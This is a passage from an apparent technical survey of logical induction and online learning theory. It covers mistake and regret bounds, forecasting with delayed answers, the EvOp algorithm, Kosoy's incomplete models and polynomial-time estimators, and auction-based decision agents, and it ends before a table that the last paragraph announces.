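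Even with prompt answers and a short list of experts, low profits for traders need not mean accurate prices. Vovk repeats a standard example in which the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0 while the forecast is always 0.5. These forecasts are well calibrated, and a trader who ignores the day number makes no lasting profit from them, but each one misses the outcome by 0.5. A trader who bets on 1 on odd days and on 0 on even days would profit. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on whether the class of traders includes one like this. Perdomo and Recht similarly point out that forecasts with low regret are only as good as the rivals they are compared with.

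Perdomo and Recht also show how a forecaster can satisfy a weak test without looking at data. Suppose it must announce a number each day so that the outcome falls at or below that number on 90 per cent of days. It can announce the largest possible value on nine days out of ten and the smallest on the tenth. The error shrinks like $1/T$, close to the fastest possible rate, even though the announcements contain no information about the outcomes.

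Logical induction sets a demanding standard because its comparison class contains every efficiently computable trader. Some of these traders can exploit a pattern as simple as a difference between odd and even days, so a logical inductor must eventually price that pattern correctly. Hedge and Kelly markets have a weaker guarantee, since their comparison classes may not include a strategy that detects the pattern, but the guarantee comes with an explicit regret bound.

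### Bounds that depend on the unknown truth

LIA's cap is different for each trader, so no single error bound covers every pattern a trader might exploit. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2024), Lu studied guarantees of this kind for a learner who faces a sequence $x$ of yes-or-no questions and sees the true answer after each guess. The true answers follow a fixed hypothesis $h$ from a known class, and the learner wants to make only finitely many errors. Lu distinguishes three guarantees by what the error bound $m$ may depend on.

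| Guarantee | Quantifiers, for a given learner | What the bound may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\exists m\ \forall h\ \forall x$ | Only the class |
| Non-uniform | $\forall h\ \exists m\ \forall x$ | The true hypothesis |
| Consistency | $\forall h\ \forall x\ \exists m$ | The true hypothesis and the questions |

Kelly markets with a fixed number of equally rich traders have a uniform regret bound. Solomonoff's bound is non-uniform because it depends on the length of the program for the true source. LIA's cap is also non-uniform, since it depends on the trader's place in the enumeration and its budget, but not on the sentences or how quickly they are proved. The logical induction criterion on its own is weaker than even consistency. Its bounds may also depend on which logical inductor is used, whereas Lu's learner is fixed.

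A class of functions can have a uniform mistake bound even if it is very large. One example is the class of all functions that equal 1 at a single real number and 0 everywhere else. A learner who guesses 0 until its first mistake makes at most one, because that mistake identifies the function. The class of functions that switch from 0 to 1 at some rational number has no uniform bound, because an opponent can keep asking about points ever closer to the switch. But a learner can list the rational numbers and test them in order, so the number of mistakes is finite and depends on where the true switch point is in the list.

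Lu proved that a non-uniform bound exists exactly when the class is a union of a list of smaller classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$, each with a uniform bound. Let $d_n$ be the smallest possible bound for $H_n$, called its *Littlestone dimension*. The learner runs the best method for every $H_n$ side by side and records the number of errors $e_n$ each has made. Each round it follows the method with the lowest score $e_n + n$, so methods for later classes start with higher scores. If the true hypothesis is in $H_k$, the score of that class's method never exceeds $d_k + k$. The learner therefore follows only the first $d_k + k$ methods, and each makes at most $d_k + k$ errors while being followed, which gives at most $(d_k + k)^2$ errors in total. For a hypothesis in the tenth class with $d_{10} = 3$, the bound is 169.

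Prior weights can give a much better bound than this handicap. If each class contains a single function, Lu's bound for the thousandth function is a million errors. Suppose the learner instead gives the $k$th function a weight of $1/\big(k(k+1)\big)$, guesses the answer with more total weight, and discards the functions that were wrong. Each error at least halves the remaining weight, so if the thousandth function is right, the learner makes at most 19 errors. If no function in the class is exactly right, Lu's theory gives regret that grows like $\sqrt T$, with a factor that depends on the rival's place in the list. For classes that cannot be split up in this way, the regret per round can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

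Lu's learner may be any mathematical function, even one that no program computes. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, asked what happens when the learner has to be a program. Their opponent only has to keep every answer so far consistent with some member of the class, and need not fix the hypothesis in advance. They found a class whose members a program can list, and which a learner that need not be a program can learn with finitely many errors, but which no program can learn. But if the class has a uniform error bound, a program that can list the members can also learn them with a uniform bound.

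Being able to list the members is essential. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (2024) constructs a class that an abstract learner can learn with at most two errors, but that no program can learn with any fixed limit on errors.

Kalociński and Steifer also show that, for some classes, a program can succeed when the answers fit the class, but no program can keep regret low when they don't. A program that only has to handle answers that fit the class may run forever after an answer that fits no member, while a forecaster facing arbitrary answers must keep producing forecasts. They proved that a program can handle arbitrary answers exactly when some computable list of functions includes every function the opponent could imitate. LIA meets a similar requirement through the time limits that TradingFirm imposes on its traders.

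Kalociński and Steifer also point out that a program can make finitely many errors only if every hypothesis in the class is computable. The rule that marks each sentence of Peano arithmetic as provable or unprovable is not computable. An abstract learner makes no errors on a class containing only that rule. But any program that goes through the sentences one by one, guessing whether each is provable, makes infinitely many errors, even if it receives the right answer after every guess. If the errors ever stopped, we could store the answers up to that point and let the program continue on its own guesses, and it would decide provability. Provability induction is compatible with this result because it covers only sequences made up entirely of theorems or entirely of refutable sentences.

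## Allowing for answers that arrive late

LIA limits a reinvesting trader in tenth place to 91 confirmed purchases at 90 cents or less. This limit doesn't count the theorems that LIA misprices while the trader waits for a proof before buying again. The longer the proofs take, the more such theorems there can be.

Short waits do little harm. Suppose every proof arrives exactly 100 days after the market prices the theorem on the diagonal. The trader then misses at most 99 bad prices for each one it buys at, so LIA makes at most 91 × 100 = 9,100 such errors after the trader joins. A run of daily errors would therefore end within 9,100 days.

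Now suppose the proof of the $n$th theorem arrives on day $2^n$. A trader that buys on day 1 gets its proof on day 2 and buys again. The next proofs arrive on days 4, 16 and 65,536, and the trader buys on each of those days too. Its sixth purchase has to wait until day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. Between the last two purchases LIA could price every theorem at 50 cents, and the trader would have no money free to bet against it. The limit of 91 purchases still holds, but the 91st falls on a day that we can only write as a tower of ninety 2s. (In LIA itself the tenth trader joins on day 10, so its purchases come even later, on days 10, 1,024 and $2^{1{,}024}$.)

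### Splitting the stake

In a footnote to *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose traders like this one for ease of proof, and that a clever trader would profit faster. A trader could improve on this one by dividing its money among many purchases at once.

On day $t$, the deductive process has proved only about the first $\log_2 t$ theorems, so everything the trader bought after day $\log_2 t$ is still unsettled. On day 65,536, for example, that includes everything the trader bought from day 17 onwards. Its budget has to cover the combined loss on all those purchases.

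Let $M$ be the trader's starting budget plus its profits on purchases up to day 16. The trader can spend at most $M$ over days 17 to 65,536. If no price in that stretch is below $p$, each dollar returns at most $1/p$, so the trader has at most $M/p$ when the proofs arrive. It could get the same amount by putting all of $M$ on one theorem at price $p$. The same holds for every stretch between the dates 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, so splitting the stake doesn't make the money grow faster. It only lets the trader keep some money back in case a lower price appears later in the stretch.

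If the price stays at 50 cents, a trader that starts with one dollar can turn it into at most \$64 with everything it buys up to day $2^{65{,}536}$. LIA's cap for a tenth-place trader with that budget is \$6,144, which allows the price to stay at 50 cents until a day whose number is an exponential tower of eleven 2s.

The trader could free its money early by selling a share whose price has risen before the proof arrives, but it never gets this chance if the market keeps each price at 50 cents until then.

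### Regret grows with the total delay

The regret bounds for Hedge and Kelly markets assume that the forecaster learns the answer after every round. In *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) studied the case where an opponent can delay the answers. Their forecaster chooses a point each round from a convex set of diameter 1, and the loss is a convex function with slope at most $L$. The forecaster uses gradient descent, taking a small step downhill each time an answer arrives. For a single price between 0 and 1 with squared loss, $L$ is 2, and each answer moves the price towards the truth by $2\eta$ times the error of the original forecast, where $\eta$ is the step size.

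Let $D$ be the sum of the delays over $T$ rounds, with a delay of 1 for an answer that arrives before the next round. The regret against the best fixed point is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\eta} + \eta L^2\Big(\frac T2 + 2D\Big).$$

The term with $D$ is the extra loss from acting on old information. A late answer moves the forecaster in a direction that was downhill from its earlier position. Each answer that arrived in the meantime has moved the forecaster by at most $\eta L$, which adds at most $\eta L^2$ to the loss. Quanrud and Khashabi show that the number of these intervening answers, added up over all rounds, is at most $2D$.

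The best step size η gives the bound $L\sqrt{T+4D}$. Choosing it requires knowing $D$ in advance, but the forecaster can instead keep a running total, adding the number of missing answers each round, and adjust the step size as the total grows. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) likewise adapts a single agent's step size to unbounded delays, using the agent's knowledge of which answers are still missing.

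The table gives the bound for squared loss over a million rounds. An answer that arrives after the last round cannot affect any forecast, so it counts as arriving at the end of that round.

| Wait for the answer to round $t$ | Total delay $D$ | Regret at most | Regret per round at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁶ | 4,472 | 0.0045 |
| 100 rounds | 10⁸ | 40,050 | 0.04 |
| $\sqrt t$ rounds | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 103,000 | 0.10 |
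| $t$ rounds | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2,000,000 | 2.0 |
| Until round $2^t$ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2,830,000 | 2.8 |

The last two bounds are trivial, because squared loss never exceeds 1 per round and so regret never exceeds $T$. In general, the bound is trivial once $D$ reaches about $T^2/16$. The guarantee can still be useful when delays grow without limit, as with $\sqrt t$, but they must grow more slowly than $t$ for the regret per round to vanish.

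When the $t$-th answer arrives on day $2^t$, almost all of the answers are still missing at any time. The total delay is then close to $T^2/2$, the largest possible, and the bound gives no information for any $T$.

Slower exponential growth in the delay only postpones the problem. Suppose the delay is $1.001^t$ rounds, which is about 3 rounds at round 1,000 and 55 at round 4,000. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 loses 0.25 per round without any feedback, so the bound on gradient descent is useful only when it is below 0.25. The bound first drops below 0.25 at about round 375, reaches its lowest value of 0.16 near round 1,700, and is back above 0.25 by about round 4,350. After about round 11,000 it exceeds the largest possible loss.

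### Recent bounds and their limits

A better algorithm cannot avoid this growth. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives a method that turns any algorithm for immediate feedback into one for delayed feedback, without advance knowledge of the delays. The new algorithm's regret splits into the original algorithm's regret and the distance its forecasts drift while answers are outstanding. For convex losses, the total regret is of order $\sqrt D + \sqrt T$, which matches known lower bounds up to a constant factor.

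Losses that curve upwards everywhere, as squared loss does, allow a better bound if few answers are outstanding at once. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) replaced the longest delay in earlier bounds with σ, the largest number of answers outstanding at once. The delay adds at most the smaller of $\sigma \ln T$ and $\sqrt D$, up to a constant factor. One answer that takes a million rounds makes the longest delay a million but σ only 1. With answers on day $2^t$, however, σ is nearly $T$ and $\sqrt D$ is about $0.7T$, so neither gives a useful bound. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) gives bounds in σ and $D$ for a single learner that doesn't need to know the delays or how curved the losses are.

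If only a few answers are very late, the forecaster can skip those rounds. In a scheme from Ryabchenko and colleagues, each skipped round adds 1 to the bound and its delay no longer counts. If 100 answers out of a million never arrive, they can add about 100 million to the total delay, or 10,000 to its square root, whereas skipping them adds only 100 to the bound. With doubling delays, the forecaster would have to skip nearly every round.

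The trader's limited budget keeps it from having many bets open at once, but a similar restriction does fairly little harm in online learning problems with delayed answers. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) studies a learner that can track only $C$ unanswered rounds at a time and never sees the answers to the rest. If the learner is told in advance how long each answer will take, a $C$ proportional to $\log T$ is enough to match the regret of a learner that tracks every round, up to logarithmic factors. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends this result to general convex losses. The delays themselves can do far more harm. The 2025 paper notes that once the total delay $D$ is of order $T^2$, regret proportional to $T$ is unavoidable.

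### Coins that nobody can learn in time

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) looked for a guarantee that holds despite such delays. They wanted to model a learner that sees the results of many small computations and has to predict the results of larger ones that nobody has time to run. In one of their examples, the $n$th question is whether the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7.

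The environment in this setting is random, because "the correct probability given what the learner has seen" then has a clear meaning, which it lacks for the digits of π. The environment produces outcomes $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and each day reveals finitely many of them, possibly none. It may never reveal some outcomes. The learner can consult a list of forecasters, which may abstain on some rounds. The obvious goal is *consistency*, meaning that the expected regret divided by the number of rounds tends to 0.

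The counterexample is a sequence of fair coins. The first coin determines one outcome, the second determines ten identical outcomes, the third a hundred, and so on. The learner must make all its forecasts about a coin before seeing how it landed. The best forecast is always 0.5, which loses 0.25 per round under squared loss. Of two competing forecasters, one always predicts heads with certainty and the other always predicts tails with certainty.

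After four coins there have been 1,111 rounds, and the 0.5 forecaster has lost about 278 points. Whichever gambler called the fourth coin correctly has lost at most 111, all of it on earlier coins. The best possible forecaster is therefore at least 166 points behind one of the gamblers, or 0.15 per round, and the same happens after every later coin.

Other forecasters fare no better on average. Take $n$ rounds that end with the last appearance of a coin, which fills about $0.9n$ of them. Whatever price $p$ a forecaster gives the coin, it loses $(1-p)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $p^2$ if it lands tails, at least 0.25 on average. The gambler who calls the coin correctly loses nothing on it, and the two gamblers together lost $0.1n$ points on all the earlier coins, or $0.05n$ each on average. The expected regret against the better gambler is therefore at least

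$$0.9n \times 0.25 - 0.05n = 0.175\,n .$$

This does not shrink relative to $n$, so no forecaster is consistent.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which covers an earlier version of the paper, a reviewer disputed the example, believing that the optimal forecaster's regret does vanish in expectation. The reviewer is right if the rival is chosen before the coins land, because either gambler then has an expected loss of 0.5 per round and the optimal forecaster easily beats it in expectation. But the paper's definition compares the forecaster with whichever rival turned out best, and under that definition the regret does not vanish.

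Another reviewer in the same collection reached the negative conclusion more directly. If the $n$th answer takes about $e^n$ rounds, only about $\log T$ answers have arrived by round $T$, and no learner can determine which expert to follow. The reviewer also asked why the paper did not apply exponential weights, as Hedge does, to the answers that have arrived. The coin example suggests a reason. Once the answers for four coins are in, Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1 would give the lucky gambler more than ten million times as much weight as the 0.5 forecaster, and later coins would keep shifting weight from one gambler to the other.

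Giving later rounds less weight helps somewhat. If round $n$ counts in proportion to $1/n$, each coin has roughly equal influence and the gamblers lose their advantage. *No Weighted-Regret Learning* (2021) proves that two standard algorithms can make a weighted form of regret vanish even when delays grow like $t \log t$. But Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor note that the $1/n$ weights fail if the $k$th coin appears $10^{10^k}$ times. One could choose new weights to suit that environment, though they regard this as close to building in the right forecaster from the start.

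### Comparing forecasters on a few rounds

The gamblers succeed by making many bets on one coin before any answer arrives. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), prevents this by comparing two forecasters only on an *independent subsequence* of rounds. It picks a round on which they disagree by more than a margin $1/m$ and waits for the answer before picking another.

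Let $s$ be the rounds picked so far for forecasters $i$ and $j$, and let $\ell_i(k)$ be the loss of forecaster $i$ on round $k$. EvOp gives forecaster $i$ the score

$$\max_{j,\,m}\Big[\, i - j - m + \sum_{k \in s}\Big(\ell_i(k) - \ell_j(k) - \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{2m^2}\Big)\Big]$$

and copies the forecaster with the lowest score. The number ρ measures how strongly the loss curves, and is 2 for squared loss, while ε is any fixed positive number below 1. A forecaster's score is thus its worst result against any rival. Forecasters further down the list start with a handicap, and the small allowance subtracted on each comparison means that a rival has to prove more the longer it takes.

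For the coins, the comparison between a gambler and the 0.5 forecaster includes at most one round per coin, so a lucky run on a long-lived coin counts only once. The gambler's excess loss is 0.75 when it is wrong and −0.25 when it is right, which averages to 0.25. The forecasts differ by 0.5, so EvOp can use $m = 3$, for which the allowance is less than 0.12. The gambler's score therefore drifts upwards.

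Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor call a forecaster *Bayes-optimal* if, with probability 1, the environment eventually reveals everything the forecaster predicts, and each forecast minimises the expected loss given what the learner has seen. Their main theorem is that if the list contains a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence of rounds, the gap between its loss and EvOp's on the $n$th of those rounds tends to 0. The proof shows that an optimal forecaster's score stays bounded, while the score of any forecaster whose predictions keep differing from the optimal ones by a fixed margin tends to infinity. The handicap leaves only finitely many candidates below any bound, so EvOp eventually copies forecasters whose predictions converge to the optimal ones.

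The theorem gives no guarantee if the list contains only good but imperfect forecasters. The logical induction criterion requires less, since it protects against every efficiently computable trader, whether or not any of them is optimal. One reviewer also found gaps in the proofs. For example, they treated the number of comparisons as fixed when it is random. The current online version of the paper bounds the probability separately for each possible number.

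### A time bound that climbs in towers

For a finite list of forecasters, the paper also gives a time bound. Let $g(n)$ be a day by which the answer to round $n$ has arrived, and let $h(n)$ be a day by which any given rival has disagreed with the optimal forecaster again after day $n$. Then, with probability at least $1-p$, EvOp agrees exactly with the optimal forecaster from day $N$ on, where

$$N \propto (h \circ g)^{\log p}(1).$$

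The exponent is the number of times $g$ and then $h$ are applied, starting from 1. The formula needs interpretation because $\log p$ is negative when the probability of failure $p$ is small. According to the proof in the appendix, the number of repetitions grows in proportion to $\log(1/p)$, plus a constant that depends on the forecasters and the loss.

Each repetition stands for one more independent comparison. The table assumes that the forecasters disagree every day, so $h(n) = n+1$.

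| Independent comparisons | Day reached if answers take 100 days | Day reached if the $n$th answer arrives on day $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 3 |
| 2 | 203 | 9 |
| 3 | 304 | 513 |
| 4 | 405 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

With a fixed delay the bound is reasonable. Halving the chance of failure adds a fixed number of comparisons, and each takes 101 days. With doubling delays, the day of each comparison is exponential in the day of the previous one, as it was for the trader that waits for its proofs. The coin environment is worse still, because the paper defines the answer to round $n$ as arriving at about day $10^{n-1}$, so the first four comparisons fall on about days 1, 3, 113 and $10^{112}$.

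If some answers never arrive, $g$ is infinite and there is no bound. This happens, for example, when the questions concern the outputs of arbitrary programs, some of which run forever. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement".

### Unbiasedness from feedback

Logical inductors face the same difficulty when the sentences in a sequence are a mixture of true and false. To profit from a bias in the prices, a trader has to know its direction, and it may have no way to find out except from past answers. (Provability induction avoids this problem because all the sentences are theorems, so the trader knows from the start that it should buy.)

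The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *unbiasedness from feedback* makes the requirement explicit. Choose an increasing sequence of days $f(1), f(2), f(3), \dots$ and average the market's errors on the diagonal over those days only. The average error tends to 0 if a program can work out whether the sentence from day $f(n)$ is true in a number of steps proportional to $f(n+1)$. In other words, each answer must be available before the market makes the next forecast that counts. (The choice of days must itself be reasonably easy to compute, and the theorem also allows weighted averages.)

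Without this condition, only recurring unbiasedness is guaranteed, so the average can repeatedly swing away from 0. The clusters of sentences about late digits of π, used earlier to show those swings, are the logical version of the repeated coins. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the version with feedback is "perhaps the best we can hope for".

Suppose it takes $2^n$ steps to find out whether the $n$th sentence is true. The days that count can then be 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and $2^{65{,}536}$, the same days on which the one-at-a-time trader could buy. Even if the sentences behave like fair coin flips and the market prices each at 0.5, the average error over those six forecasts will typically be about 0.2. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about a hundred forecasts, and the hundredth falls on a day whose number is an exponential tower of ninety-nine 2s.

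## Changing the problem so that rates can be proved

Researchers have proved much better rates than these towers of exponents by changing the problem. Some drop formal logic and reveal an outcome after every round, some average errors over many similar questions, and others ask whether an agent's choices earn the rewards it expected. LIA's cap on traders' winnings also suggests a way to add a numerical bound to the logical induction criterion.

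### Models that cover only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and former research associate at MIRI, wrote or co-wrote several of these papers. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces truth assignments with the points of any compact space, such as the space of infinite sequences of coin flips. Each day's price list becomes a probability measure on that space. The deductive process becomes a shrinking sequence of closed sets, one for each day, containing the points still possible on that day.

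In this version, prices obey the laws of probability every day, because each day's prices come from a probability measure on the surviving points. Logical induction guarantees this only in the limit. For example, if $D_{1000}$ contains the sentence "φ and ψ are not both true", then the price of "φ or ψ" on day 1,000 is exactly the sum of the prices of φ and ψ. In exchange, Kosoy deliberately ignores the problem of finding the prices and uses a fixed-point theorem to prove only that suitable ones exist.

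Kosoy's proof also ends with a cap on each trader's profit. The cap is the most that the other traders can lose, divided by the trader's weight in the mixture. With LIA's weights, trader $k$ with budget $b$ can win at most $2 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars after joining. In LIA, which finds prices only approximately, the cap is $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars.

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) applied the same kind of market to sequences of observations. A complete statistical model is a single probability distribution over all possible courses of events. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of these distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The model holds if the true distribution is in the set.

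For example, suppose bits arrive in pairs and the two bits of a pair are always equal. The incomplete model for this pattern contains every distribution in which all pairs match. It doesn't restrict which pairs are 00 and which are 11, so the sequence of pairs may follow a rule far too complicated for the forecaster. As MIRI pointed out when announcing the paper, a forecaster can therefore make predictions about an environment more complex than itself.

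Kosoy proves that, for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that holds. The theorem gives no convergence rate. Its proof assigns each model gamblers who bet only when their expected profit, if the model holds, is at least a fixed fraction of the money at risk. If the forecasts kept disagreeing with a true model by a fixed amount, its gamblers' winnings would almost surely grow without limit, which the market prevents. The total disagreement is therefore finite, but the proof gives no bound on it. Gamblers can have bad luck, and some of their bets depend on observations far in the future. A gambler has to stop betting while too much money depends on those observations, just as a trader in logical induction has to wait for proofs.

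For the matching bits, however, we can calculate a numerical bound from the weights in Kosoy's proof. The gambler in place $k$ has a weight of at least $1/k^2$, and all the gamblers together can lose at most $\pi^4/36 \approx 2.7$ dollars, so this gambler can win at most about $2.7k^2$ dollars. Suppose it bets, after seeing the first bit of each pair, that the next bit will match. Whenever the forecaster gives a match a probability of 90 per cent or less, the gambler gains at least 10 cents. If the gambler is in tenth place, it can win at most about 270 dollars, so the forecaster can make at most about 2,700 such forecasts after the gambler joins.

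### A bound that does not grow with time

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved a general bound for a finite list of models that apply separately to each round. Their forecaster is a prediction market with one bettor for each model, an idea they took partly from logical induction. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. This limits how much any one bettor can win, as in a Kelly market.

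They measure error by *Hellinger distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Let $e_t$ be the squared distance from the forecast in round $t$ to the nearest distribution that a true model allows. If the list has $m$ models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;\le\; \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $T$. The bound applies to the matching bits if we treat each pair as one round. A forecast that assigns probability $q$ to a match has $e_t = 1-\sqrt q$, which is at least 0.051 when $q$ is 0.9 or less. With 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.01$, the total error is at most 12.2. So, with 99 per cent probability, the forecaster assigns a match a probability of 90 per cent or less at most 237 times, however long the sequence runs and whoever chooses the pairs. For a million models,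 the limit is 372 times.

If the models form a continuous, finite-dimensional family, the bound grows in proportion to the family's dimension times $\log T$. In both cases, as with the Kelly market, the bound limits the total error but not when the last error occurs.

### Regret against the worst case

An agent that makes decisions with an incomplete model needs a suitable standard of comparison. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting times. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but their choice between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. Each setting of the lights is therefore compatible with a whole set of traffic patterns.

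Kosoy compares the city's results with the best it could guarantee if it knew those sets. Each setting has a lowest expected reward under the model, and the benchmark is the highest of these. The regret after $N$ rounds is $N$ times the benchmark, minus the city's expected total reward when traffic behaves as badly as the model permits.

For a class of problems that includes this one, Kosoy proves that an explicit algorithm has regret of at most

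$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt N \;+\; D_Z^2\, C,$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The parameters are:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $D_Z$ | Dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses |
| $D_W$ | Number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the expected outcome |
| $R$ | Size of the largest hypothesis, in a norm suited to the problem |
| $S$ | A number up to 1, which is small if the allowed distributions meet the boundary of the possible ones at a shallow angle |
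| $C$ | Range of the rewards |

Regret per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. When the set of outcomes is finite, Appel and Kosoy improve the factor $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. Their agent chooses actions that either have low regret or help to tell the models apart. It must also avoid relying on inflated forecasts of its own rewards, so their market includes a pessimistic trader that always bets that the reward will be lower than forecast. With 99 per cent probability, this trader keeps the total overestimate below about $4.7\sqrt T$, or 470 points over 10,000 rounds.

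These results have limitations even outside logic. An agent with no regret in this sense may still do much worse than the best fixed choice if the world is more favorable than the worst case. Kosoy's theorem also applies only to hypotheses in the form of linear equations. In simple examples where each hypothesis is an inequality, such as "this option pays at least 0.6 on average", Kosoy found that the achievable regret is often poor. Appel and Kosoy set aside efficient computation.

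### Why these bounds stop short of arithmetic

An incomplete model can make predictions about other sentences without making any about a sentence that refers to the market's own price. Self-referential sentences are therefore not the main obstacle to applying these results to arithmetic.

The number of patterns is a larger problem. No finite-dimensional space contains all the patterns that efficient programs can find among the sentences of arithmetic, so $D_Z$ would be infinite. Giving the bettors unequal starting wealth might repair the forecasting bound. The $2m$ in that bound is one over the starting wealth of each model's bettor, so a bettor that starts with less wealth should have its own, weaker bound, as traders do in LIA.

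Late answers are harder to deal with. Appel and Kosoy's bettors settle their bets after every round, when they learn the whole outcome. A mathematical sentence may not be proved until day $2^n$, or may never be proved, and the bettors' wealth would remain tied up in the meantime. The market also has to set odds on complete outcomes, and a round with 100 sentences has $2^{100}$ of them.

### Averaging over many questions

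Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, kept the mathematical questions but assumed that they come from a known probability distribution. Kosoy's opening example is a bet on whether the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is prime. Someone who can't factor it in their head can still check that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Combining this with the density of primes near that size gives a probability of about 22 per cent. The number is not prime (it is 271 × 28,099), but the estimate is reasonable because it would do well on average over many such licence plates.

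For each size $k$, let $\mathcal D^k$ be a distribution over questions, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a program $P$ that runs in time polynomial in $k$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{x \sim \mathcal D^k}\big[(P(k,x)-f(x))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{x \sim \mathcal D^k}\big[(Q(k,x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

for every polynomial-time rival $Q$. The excess error $\varepsilon(k)$ must be *negligible*, which means that it shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$. Another version of the definition has a separate parameter $K$ for computing resources and allows an excess of $M/(K+1)$, so doubling $K$ roughly halves the allowance.

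The definition therefore fixes how fast the excess error must shrink, but it doesn't give a numerical bound on that error for a given $k$ or $K$, because ε and $M$ may depend on the rival. If $M$ is a million for some rival, the inequality gives no useful comparison with that rival until $K$ is in the millions.

Calibration follows with a rate of the same kind. Suppose the questions to which $P$ gives a probability between $a$ and $b$ always make up at least a fixed share of the total. Then, under some technical conditions, the fraction of them with the answer yes lies between $a$ and $b$, up to an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, a margin that logical inductors do not have.

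Averaging is essential to this theory. Suppose there were only one question for each $k$, like the single sentence that a logical inductor prices on day $n$ of a diagonal, and that $P$ had two rivals, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. One rival is right on every question, so the squared error of $P$ could be at most the larger of the two allowances. Both allowances are negligible, so $P$ would effectively have to give the right answer every time. A forecaster that gives 10 per cent each day to "the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7" would fail this test, even though there may be no efficient way to do better. Kosoy uses a version of this argument to show that some problems have no optimal estimator. Forecasts about π could be graded in this way if positions were instead drawn at random between $10^k$ and $2 \cdot 10^k$.

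Kosoy also proves that, for one specially chosen notion of small error, optimal estimators exist whenever a program can efficiently generate questions together with their answers. For example, a question might give the product of two random primes and ask for the last digit of the smaller one. A program that generates the primes first can read the answer from them, while a solver who sees only the product may have to factor it.

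The estimator generates $l^4$ solved examples, tries every program of up to $l$ bits on them within a time limit, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. We can calculate a bound on its error in advance. With $l = 20$, there are 160,000 examples and about 2.1 million programs. If the example answers are exact, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 99 per cent probability, the chosen program's average squared error is within 0.016 of the lowest among those programs. The search takes about $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ program runs, and the bound covers only programs of up to 20 bits that finish within the time limit.

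This approach excludes questions that nobody knows how to settle, although logical inductors have to assign probabilities to those too. Anyone can resolve a bet on whether 7614829 is prime with a calculation of known length. Kosoy contrasts this bet with "there are no odd perfect numbers", for which nobody knows how long a resolution would take, and with the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

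### Decisions by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the market idea to agents who choose between options, and they acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit. Each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. In the limit, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

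An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows that the usual kind of regret bound can't hold in this setting. An agent can take a safe option that pays 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent takes the safe option in a fraction $s$ of rounds, for an average reward of $s/2$. If we hold the payoffs fixed, always gambling would have paid $s$ on average, and always playing safe would have paid 0.5. The agent's regret per round is therefore the larger of $s/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, which is at least 0.25. Yet taking the safe option every time is the best such an agent can do.

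Like LIA, the algorithm they construct has finite bounds that the criterion lacks. In each round's auction, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The winner pays its bid, which becomes the agent's estimate, and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round so that it can eventually afford a winning bid. Since no hypothesis can go into debt, the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance.

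Suppose the first hypothesis always recommends an option worth 0.4 and promises exactly that. The tenth recommends an option worth 0.5, and the others promise nothing. The tenth's allowance must add up to more than 0.4 before it can win an auction, and until then the agent loses 0.1 per round. The table compares Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance with a larger one that also meets their conditions.

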